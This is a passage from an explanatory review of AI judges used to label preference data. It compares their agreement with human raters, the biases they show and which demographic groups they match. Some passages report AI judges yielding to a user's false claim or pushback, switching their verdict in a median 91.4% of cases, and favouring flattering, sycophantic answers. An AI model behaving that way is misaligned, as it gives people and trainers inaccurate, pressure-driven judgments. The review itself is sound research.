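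Lee and colleagues then tested whether people liked the trained models. They started with a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, then trained one version on AI labels and another on human labels. Three raters judged the responses to each prompt. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the raters ranked the responses. For harmless dialogue, they marked each response as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe.

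| What the raters judged | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries: the same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue, so neither had a clear lead. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and the extra length accounted for over half of their advantage over the starting model. The length adjustment estimates the result for summaries of equal length.

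These results show that AI labels were good enough to produce models people liked, but not that the two sets of labels reflected the same preferences, since people can like two different summaries equally. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as a writer's age, while the model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. They found no significant difference in quality in a blind check of 70 examples. They also used an AI judge's verdicts to help choose which saved version of each model to evaluate, so AI preferences affected both models.

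The harmlessness result shows that disagreement with human labels need not mean worse labels. The judge disagreed with the human labels on more than a quarter of the harmlessness pairs, yet training on its labels produced more responses that people rated harmless than training on the human labels did. The original labellers and the later raters may have had different standards, or the original labels may have contained more errors.

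A reward model's agreement with people is no more reliable a predictor of the final model's quality. In another test with summaries, Lee and colleagues produced two sets of AI labels with different prompts. The set that agreed more with human labels led to the better final model, but the reward model trained on it matched held-out human labels on only 74.2% of pairs, compared with 77.9% for the reward model trained on the other set.

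### Correcting for chance

A judge that tosses a coin will match half of all two-way labels. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, asks how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge has covered:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often the AI judge and the human labelers use each label. If both responses win half the time, pₑ is 0.5, and 78% agreement gives a kappa of (0.78 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

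The correction makes it easier to compare studies with different numbers of options. The kappas below assume that each option is used equally often, which is only roughly true:

| Comparison | Agreement rate | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one student, ties allowed | 59.7% | 33% | 0.40 |
| Two students, ties allowed (average) | 56.1% | 33% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 Large and a human label, summaries | 78.0% | 50% | 0.56 |
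| PaLM 2 Large and a human label, helpfulness | 69.1% | 50% | 0.38 |
| PaLM 2 Large and a human label, harmlessness | 72.1% | 50% | 0.44 |

GPT-4's 59.7% looks much worse than PaLM 2's 69.1% on helpfulness, but after correction it is slightly better.

Chance agreement rises when labels are lopsided. If people prefer the first of two models in 80% of pairs and the judge prefers it in 90%, they would agree on 74% of pairs even if the judge's choices were unrelated to the people's. An agreement rate of 78% would then give a kappa of only 0.15. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with the majority label of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini, presumably because Gemini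 chose the experts' usual favourite more often regardless of the sample.

### Judges in 2026

Judges newer than GPT-4 and PaLM 2 still fall well short of 100% agreement with humans on open-ended requests. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The median kappa between judge and voter was 0.22. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, at 0.30, and GPT-6 Luna the lowest, at 0.05. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.20, less than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.27. Han and Kim point out that a higher kappa here means a judge's preferences are closer to those of Arena voters, not that its verdicts are more correct.

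Part of the shortfall comes from how the study handled ties. Han and Kim left out comparisons that the voter had called a tie, but they let judges answer "tie" and also recorded a tie if a judge changed its choice when the responses swapped places. Between 12% and 22% of each judge's verdicts were ties, which could never match a vote because the remaining votes all picked a winner. Three of the judges were cheaper models from different companies. When all three chose a winner, the figures imply that each disagreed with the voter about a third of the time.

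Results on data analysis are similar. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted their own data and voted on two complete reports written by AI agents. On 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. With balanced labels, those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.32 to 0.34.

AI judges can agree with people much more closely when people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges on 1,994 items with three human annotations each. The average kappa between two people was 0.80, and 27 of the judges reached the study's top tier, including GPT-4.1, with a kappa of 0.79. A kappa of 0.3 on Arena votes therefore doesn't mean that AI judges do poorly on every kind of comparison.

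In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) applied the fair test missing from the UltraFeedback study to software engineering. They reanalysed ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' notes on what they changed), removing one human rater at a time and measuring that person's agreement with the median of the rest. This gives a human baseline for a judge that is also scored against a median. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa but gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale.

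Changing the baseline removed most of GPT-4's apparent advantage over human raters in one comparison. The task was to rate how well commit messages explain a change. On the half of the messages that raters disputed most, GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the pooled human ratings, while the raters scored 0.40 against one another. A held-out rater scored 0.57 against the pooled ratings of the others, and the gap between that score and GPT-4's was not statistically significant.

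He and colleagues found a second way that an AI judge can falsely appear to beat human raters. If researchers select the items on which certain raters disagree, the selection itself makes those raters look bad, and any outsider will look better. When a human rater took the outsider's place on disputed code summaries, that person "beat" the other raters by more than GPT-4-turbo did. Over all items, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 fell significantly below the held-out human on every criterion. These are ratings of single items in one field, so the result may not apply to pairs of chat responses.

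### The same rate from different errors

An agreement rate measures how often an AI judge's labels match human labels, but not whether its disagreements favor one kind of response. For example, two judges could each label 1,000 pairs and disagree with the human label on 300. People preferred the longer response in half of the pairs. The first judge's errors are random, while the second's all come from choosing the longer response when people preferred the shorter one.

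| | Random errors | Errors towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 70% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correct when people prefer the longer response | 350 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Correct when people prefer the shorter response | 350 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Longer response labelled better | 500 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |

In the first judge's labels, the response people prefer wins 70% of the time, whatever its length. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score that response higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, so a student model trained on the scores still moves towards what people prefer.

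The second judge picks the shorter response in only 40% of the pairs where people prefer it. Unless something else in the text distinguishes those 200 pairs from the 300 it gets wrong, the reward model learns a gap of log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, between the shorter response and the longer one, so it scores the longer one higher. The student then learns to write long responses even when people prefer short ones.

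Real judges make both kinds of error, and several results indicate that the systematic kind is substantial. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 openly available judges on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse answer looks better. On these pairs, averaged over both orders of the responses, the judges matched the human label only 45.6% of the time. Random errors alone can't push a judge below 50%. On the easy part of the benchmark, the median judge scored 89%. The low score shows that judges follow surface features, but the difficult pairs were built to mislead, so it doesn't show how often this matters in an ordinary dataset.

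The data-analysis reports are closer to ordinary use. The three judges had almost identical agreement rates there, but they tended to differ from users in the same ways. Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of pairs, and the judges did so in 56.7%. The judges more often chose the report whose author had made more tool calls, such as running code. Sun and colleagues also picked out 37 pairs in which the judges rated one report as having better figures and the other as more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, and users did so in 40.5%. Since the judges themselves decided which report was more correct, this is evidence that they and the users had different priorities, but not that the users were wrong.

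Different AI judges tend to disagree with people on the same pairs. Han and Kim's three cheaper judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons where all three picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened in 3.5% of them. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged comparisons from 2026. When all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

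Shared bias among the judges would produce this pattern, but so would careless votes. If a user clicks on the response that nearly everyone else would reject, every competent judge will disagree with that vote. Han and Kim had only one vote per comparison, so they could not separate the two explanations. Their results for whole systems suggest that noise in the votes plays a large part. Individual lapses average out across many comparisons of the same two systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite then favoured the same system as the voters in 22 of the 23 pairings where the voters had a clear favourite. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict in only 14 of those pairings and matched the voters in seven, so noisy votes can't be the main explanation for its disagreements.

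### How firm the human labels are

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested human preference labels with a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose between the responses in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human labels. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants did not report the switch in 182 of 200 cases (91%), and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four switches.

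One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The answer they chose explained the link with the planet Venus. The substitute wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% probably overstates how many preferences were empty. In 69 cases, the written reason fitted the response the person had originally chosen, so the preference seems to have survived even though the person didn't object to the switch. In another 71, the reason was too vague to fit either response. Only 42 reasons, or 21% of the total, drew on the substituted text. The page also showed just one response, whereas professional labelling tools often show both, and an ordinary dataset would have recorded the original click before any switch. The experiment is better evidence that many choices are weakly held than that the recorded labels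 are wrong.

In the same experiment, Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 AI judges averaged 58.2% on pairs from the same dataset. The samples differ, so the two-point gap means little, but a judge that scores in the fifties on this dataset may match its labels no less often than a new group of people would.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges. After a judge had chosen a response and given its reasons, Wu thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The judges had an advantage over the people because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a letter, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

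In another condition, the message correctly identified the judge's choice but said that the other response was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of switching to the other response was 91.4%. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and a dataset's builder normally asks for a verdict once, without challenging it. But the result suggests that a hint in the judge's instructions about the expected answer could determine many labels.

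To test how unreliable labels affect training, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with a random share of the labels reversed. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for a small model, and when 32.6% were reversed for a larger one. The small model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

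Bradley and Terry's formula explains the difference. If one response wins 80% of clean comparisons, the reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Reversing 20% of the labels at random lowers that response's share of wins to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the gap to 0.75. The gap nearly halves, but the same response still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which one does.

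Which pairs are mislabeled matters as much as how many. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it. Weak preferences are probably most common among pairs with narrow gaps, so errors in real human labels may do more damage than the same number of random errors.

Unreliable human labels limit how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose each pair has one response most people would choose on reflection, and a labeller picks it with probability q, with independent errors. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree on 73% of pairs, the lower of the estimates that Lee and colleagues cite for summaries, q is about 0.84. A judge that always picked the response people would choose on reflection would therefore match a single human label only 84% of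 the time. A judge with an agreement rate of 78% would pick that response in about 91% of pairs, compared with 84% for a labeller.

This calculation can easily overrate the judge. It counts every disagreement between humans as a mistake, although individuals and groups can have lasting differences in what they want. It also assumes that the judge and the labeller err independently. If a hurried labeller and an AI judge both prefer a response because it sounds confident, their agreement rises even though neither picked the response people would choose on reflection.

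There is also direct evidence that noise does not explain the whole gap between AI judges and people. Arena, which now sells evaluation services, trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes. By its account, this model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. No model can predict voters' random lapses, so the reward model must have learned a regular pattern in their choices that the judges' verdicts don't reflect. Similarly, in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight AI judges matched people less often than one small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on human preferences with DPO.

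## Which groups of people AI judges agree with most

A judge's agreement rate with "people" is an average over whoever supplied the human labels, so it can hide differences between groups. For example, a judge with a rate of 65% may match younger raters on 70% of pairs and older raters on 60%. Researchers can find such differences only if a dataset records who made each human judgment. Few datasets do, so most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and ratings of single texts, and little comes from comparisons of assistant responses.

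### Opinion surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. As with the soft labels in Constitutional AI, they used the model's next-word probabilities for the lettered answers, leaving out the option to refuse. They compared the resulting distribution with the answers of 60 demographic groups:

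similarity = 1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and half answers "a fair amount" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". If a model always answers "a fair amount", half the probability has to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.83. A model that always answers "not at all" has a similarity of 0.17.

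All 60 groups, including the least typical, were closer to the US population as a whole than any of the models. The models with pretraining only were closest to moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. Two of OpenAI's models show the change:

| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (after RLHF) |
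|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model text-davinci-003 was less similar than davinci to every group in the table. The drop was smallest for liberals, but people often describe this result as a move towards them. Similarity fell because text-davinci-003 usually gave one answer a probability above 99%, while the members of any real group disagree. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with 99% probability, a more uniform view than Democrats held.

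The groups closest to OpenAI's later models resemble the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. Almost none were over 65, an age group that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues don't conclude that the models got their opinions from the contractors, because OpenAI had not disclosed which data or workers it used for its products. AI21's model trained on human feedback also matched roughly the same groups as the models with pretraining only, so such training doesn't always bring a model's opinions closer to those of educated and wealthy people. The groups a model matched best also varied by topic, with text-davinci-003 closer to conservatives on religion.

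### Ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy

A model's answer to a survey question may differ from its judgment of someone else's text. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) applied the same similarity measure to 23 openly available models acting as judges. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families and had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven were only pretrained, and the other twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions, a stage that usually includes preference labels.

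The judges rated how offensive a Reddit comment was, how polite a work email was, or how intimate a tweet was, each on a five-point scale. The human data consisted of 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts, from 971 people who had given their gender, age, race and education. Occhipinti and colleagues dropped categories with very few raters, including Hispanic and non-binary people, so the results don't cover those groups.

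When the prompt named no group, all the pretrained-only judges and most of the instruction-tuned ones were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. The average gap in similarity between White and Black raters was 0.089 for pretrained-only judges and 0.047 for instruction-tuned judges. Since the greatest possible distance on a five-point scale is four steps, these gaps are equivalent to moving 36% and 19% of the probability by one step, respectively.

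On average across the three tasks, every judge was closer to raters with a college degree than to those with a high-school education or less. The judges' closeness to men and to women differed by less than 0.01. Judges with pretraining only were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned judges were closest to the youngest.

The sizes of these gaps are less reliable than their direction, because the measure is biased towards groups with more raters per text. Suppose two groups hold identical views, with half of each rating a comment 2 and half rating it 3, and a judge predicts exactly that split. If the first group has many raters, its recorded ratings match the prediction and the similarity is 1. If the second group has one rater for this comment, its only recorded rating is a 2 or a 3, and the similarity falls to 0.875 even though the groups agree.

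To remove this effect, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeated the comparison 20 times. For judges with only pretraining, most of the gap disappeared, and for a few it reversed. The racial gap also shrank for the instruction-tuned judges, but it kept the same direction in all twelve. The gap remained in a simpler test of whether the judge's most probable rating was the group's most common one.

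### Telling the judge whose view to take

If a judge agrees more with one group, a dataset's builder might try to correct this by naming another group in the prompt. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by adding a profile such as "you are White" or "you are 35 to 39 years old" and measuring whether the judge's ratings moved closer to those of the people described.

One of their examples is a Reddit comment attacking male politicians over laws on what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it, and the judge was Llama 3.1 70B:

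| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | |
| Judge, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.76 to men, 0.64 to women |
| Judge with a man's profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 0.91 to men |
| Judge with a woman's profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.67 to women |

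The men and women gave the same average rating, but the men's ratings clustered in the middle while the women's were split. When given the woman's profile, the judge put most of its probability on "not offensive", as if all women would agree. That matched the ratings of two of the four women, but not that of the one who found the comment very offensive.

Over the whole dataset, profiles improved ten of the eleven judges that had only been pretrained, and similarity rose on average for every group. For the instruction-tuned judges, the average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Profiles brought these judges closer to White raters, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education. They moved them further from women, Asian raters, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black raters, whose similarity fell by 0.033. On offensiveness alone,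 similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, it did not fall for any minority group. Profiles helped larger models no more than smaller ones.

A faithful profile would shift the judge's ratings by as much as the group really differs from the average rater. The actual shifts, on a scale from 0 to 1, were often quite different:

| Task and group | Group's difference from the average rater | Shift in instruction-tuned judges |
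|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black raters | +0.028 | +0.003 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average rater did, but giving the judges a woman's profile still made them rate comments as more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype of the group. Even when profiles improved the match with people's ratings, some of the improvement had little to do with the group named. The judges rated the emails' politeness at 0.38 on average, against 0.58 for people, so almost any profile that raised the ratings improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judges' ratings in the direction that the group's own ratings differed from the average.

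When the prompt had the judge describe itself in the first person, as if in an interview, the effect on the instruction-tuned judges became negative for all sixteen groups, so the wording of the profile doesn't explain the harm. A builder therefore can't reliably get Black raters' views on what is offensive by telling a judge to answer as a Black person.

### Judgments of what is legally reasonable

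Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found a similar lean with a different kind of question. They asked 500 people and 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for quantities that the law leaves to judgment, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model answered each of the 25 questions twenty times.

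Patel and colleagues rescaled the answers so that days, dollars and percentages counted equally, and treated each set of 25 answers as a profile. In every model family, the model's profile was closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and people with a bachelor's degree than to those of people outside each group. To measure the difference, they built thousands of artificial respondents for each group by drawing each answer at random from the group's answers to that question. The average similarity to the models was 0.702 for white respondents and 0.686 for the rest, and 0.706 for respondents with a bachelor's degree and 0.687 for those without one.

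These differences are small. If the similarities follow a bell curve, an artificial white respondent is closer to the models than an artificial non-white one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is 57% for education and 53% for gender. All the differences are statistically significant, but researchers can generate as many artificial respondents as they like, so this doesn't show that another 500 people would give the same result. Only about 65 of the people who gave reasonable amounts were not white.

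The human groups also differed significantly from each other on only 3 of the 25 questions. On one of these, lawyers' hourly fees, every model family was closer to the more educated group. The models differed most from people in general. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days.

### A study that found no consistent favourite

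Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts for each. They checked whether each AI label exactly matched each rater's label, and estimated how the chance of a match depended on the rater's gender, race and education.

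The estimated probability that the models agreed with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference. The favoured group changed with the dataset. The models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters on a set of social media posts labelled for toxicity. They agreed more with men on Wikipedia comments, but less with men on the social media posts. How much people disagreed about a text predicted whether the models agreed with a rater far better than any fact about the rater did. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with AI need not worry much about under-representing particular groups.

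That conclusion seems too optimistic for preference data. Odds of about 1.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.55, so a judge that matched one group's labels half the time would match the other's about 55% of the time. Within each dataset, the three models generally leaned the same way. Anyone who labelled the whole dataset with one of them would carry that lean into the labels, and switching to another of the three would not remove it.

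### Why the studies disagree

The two studies of text ratings used some of the same data. Both took their offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN, a dataset whose builders had recruited raters to be roughly representative of the US population. On those two tasks their results largely agree:

| Task | Group favoured in Brown and colleagues | Group favoured by instruction-tuned judges in Occhipinti and colleagues |
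|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, by race | White | White over Black in 9 of 12 judges |
| Offensiveness, by education | No college degree | High school or less in 9 of 12 |
| Politeness, by race | White | White over Black in all 12 |
| Politeness, by education | College degree | College degree in all 12 |

Much of the conflict therefore comes from how the studies summarize their results. Occhipinti and colleagues averaged over tasks and reported that the models lean towards college graduates by default, although their results for offensiveness showed the opposite. Brown and colleagues treated the same reversal as evidence that the models have no general lean.

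The choice of measure explains less. The racial gap in instruction-tuned judges remained when Occhipinti's team compared only the most common ratings, so it doesn't depend on comparing distributions. Comparing distributions can still reveal differences that a single label hides, as with the men and women who rated the Reddit comment.

How raters are grouped may matter more. Brown and colleagues combined everyone who wasn't white into one category. Black raters gave above-average politeness ratings and Asian raters gave below-average ones, by almost the same amount, so combining them hides both differences. Half of the instruction-tuned judges rated politeness more like Asian raters than like White raters.

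The reversal on race came from the toxic posts, which differ from POPQUORN in several ways. The posts' raters were volunteers on a public website, and most were not white. They also applied a narrow definition of hate speech, while Brown's team asked the models whether a post was "toxic". A group that understood hate speech more broadly could have agreed more with the models for that reason alone.

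The age of the models probably isn't the main cause, because Brown's three models and the Llama 3.1 models in the later study all date from 2024, and the two sets gave similar results on the shared data. Neither study tested the strongest judges of late 2026.

A judge can also resemble a group without having learned anything from its members. In the three rating tasks, Black raters differed most from the average rating, while White raters, the largest group in POPQUORN, stayed close to it. A judge that predicted the average would therefore be closer to White raters than to Black raters on all three. General errors can also bring a judge closer to one group. The judges rated politeness too low, which brought them closer to Asian raters, who gave the lowest ratings. But such errors can't explain every result. The judges seem to have rated intimacy too high, which should have brought them closer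 to Black raters, yet all twelve instruction-tuned judges were still closer to White raters.

Comparing matched pairs of models comes closer to a causal test, because the models in each pair share their pretraining. In these pairs, instruction-tuning changed which age group a judge resembled and made demographic profiles harmful to some groups. The comparisons don't show which part of instruction-tuning was responsible or whose data it used.

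General errors of this kind matter less for preference labels than for ratings. Suppose a judge scores two responses 0.5 and 0.3 for offensiveness, and a group of people would score them 0.6 and 0.4. The judge's ratings are too low for that group, but both would pick the second response as less offensive. Their preference labels differ only if they rank some responses in a different order.

### Comparisons of assistant responses

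PRISM, the source of the example about the South African president, records who gave each piece of feedback. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used it in 2024 to test seven reward models, including UltraRM, from the team that made UltraFeedback, and Starling, from a project that used RLAIF. Reward models score responses without written instructions, so the results may not apply to judges that follow a prompt.

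Elle turned each model's scores into percentages and compared them with the choices of PRISM's participants, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Similarity varied more between models than between demographic groups. For all participants together, it ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a model from OpenAssistant, with UltraRM at 0.887 and Starling at 0.893.

The ranking of models is hard to interpret, because a reward model can do well on this measure by giving every response a similar score. Suppose 60% of a group prefers response A to response B. A model that scores B 0.1 higher than A predicts that 48% of the group prefers A, which is off by 12 percentage points. A model that scores A 3 higher than B predicts 95%, which is off by 35 percentage points, although it ranks the two responses as most of the group does. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so a group's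 score partly reflects what its members asked about.

Elle put Santurkar's survey questions to the same seven reward models and found them closest to people from the American South with less formal education. This result was fairly consistent across the seven and is nearly the opposite of the lean in OpenAI's later models. Models trained on preference labels therefore do not all lean towards educated people. On PRISM, the groups closest to the reward models varied more from model to model. Adding a demographic description to the prompt did not reliably bring the reward models closer to the group described.

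Demographic groups may also be too coarse to describe whose preferences a judge matches. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators make 4,200 judgments on pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and explain their choices aloud. Giving an AI judge up to eight of a person's earlier judgments improved its predictions of that person's other choices by as much as 9.9 percentage points, and helped most when the explanations were included. Predictions were least accurate for people who often chose "neutral" and for those who disagreed most with the consensus.

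## What AI judges reward in a response

A judge's labels depend on which features of a response it rewards, whichever people it agrees with most. Some researchers look for these features by checking what the winning responses in existing labels have in common. This method can cover thousands of ordinary pairs, but features tend to occur together, as accuracy, length and caution did in GPT-4's answer about the South African president, so it can be hard to tell which one the judge rewarded. Other researchers change one feature of a response, such as its length, and test whether the judge's choice changes. This comes closer to finding a cause, provided that the rewriting changes only that feature.

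### Adding length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the second method to five features common in language model text: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (touching on many points without detail on any). It used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions each contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language technology.

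GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and then rewrote it twice. The first rewrite added the feature, for example by making the answer longer while changing nothing else. The second removed the feature from that version. The judges compared the two rewrites and never saw the original answer. GPT-4o may also change the tone or fix small errors when it rewrites, so if only one response in a pair had been rewritten, a judge might choose it for its polish.

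Even so, the pairs don't isolate each feature perfectly. In a published example for vagueness, the vague answer also has a series of labelled headings, while the specific one is in prose, so a judge could choose the vague answer for its structure. The instruction the paper prints for removing structure is actually for removing flattery, though this may be a copying error.

Three people judged each pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models, all trained on a collection of preference labels called Skywork, and with those of three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

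The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about the same rate as people. The AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they also chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

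The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs, where random choices would give 50%. On jargon, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs. If the models and people had chosen jargon at their actual rates but independently of each other, they would have disagreed on about 49%. Averaged over all five features, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs.

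The human verdicts on individual pairs are also less firm than these figures suggest. The published agreement rates imply that, once ties and three-way splits are set aside, all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs. Raters choosing at random would all agree on 14% to 25%, depending on how often they called a tie, so no model could reliably match the majority verdicts. People's overall rate is more informative, because random choices would have put it near 50% and it was 33.7%. The vagueness raters were unanimous on about 57% of pairs, but they were three of the paper's own authors, who regarded a preference for vague answers to such questions as a clear flaw.

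### How far the training labels explain it

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork. When only one response in a pair used a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. The reward models could easily have learned to reward lists from these labels. When only one response used jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time, a small preference compared with the 27-point gap between the models and people.

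The training labels explain even less about the other features. Length, vagueness and sycophancy had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices in the experiment, but the reward models rewarded length and vagueness much more than people did. Across all five features, the average correlation with the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training amplifies small imbalances in the labels. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing an imbalance and retraining the same model. The reward models were also built on existing Gemma and Llama models, which may already have had biases. They describe the Skywork labels as human, but the collection combines several datasets, some of which were built with the help of language models.

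The proposed correction adds new labels. Where neither response in a Skywork pair had a given feature, GPT-4o rewrote the losing response to include it, and the label still favoured the original winner. The researchers trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

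Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.7 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.0. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points for length, with a 95% interval from a 17.8-point fall to an 11.0-point rise. It rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, also within the margin of error.

How the new pairs were built explains much of this pattern. The feature is always added to a response that had already lost, so the reward model learns that the feature is bad whether or not people like it. That helps with jargon, which people mostly rejected, but it pushes the model away from lists, which they liked. No rater compared the new pairs, so the labels reflect the researchers' view of good writing, and GPT-4o supplied the examples of bad writing.

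### Citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) applied the first method, analysing existing labels, to answers to scientific questions. Its main dataset, SciArena, contains 12,249 usable pairs in which researchers chose between two answers with citations. Four openly available judges labelled the same pairs, with the answers shown in both orders. Three were general models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B), and the fourth, Skywork-Critic 70B, was trained specifically to judge.

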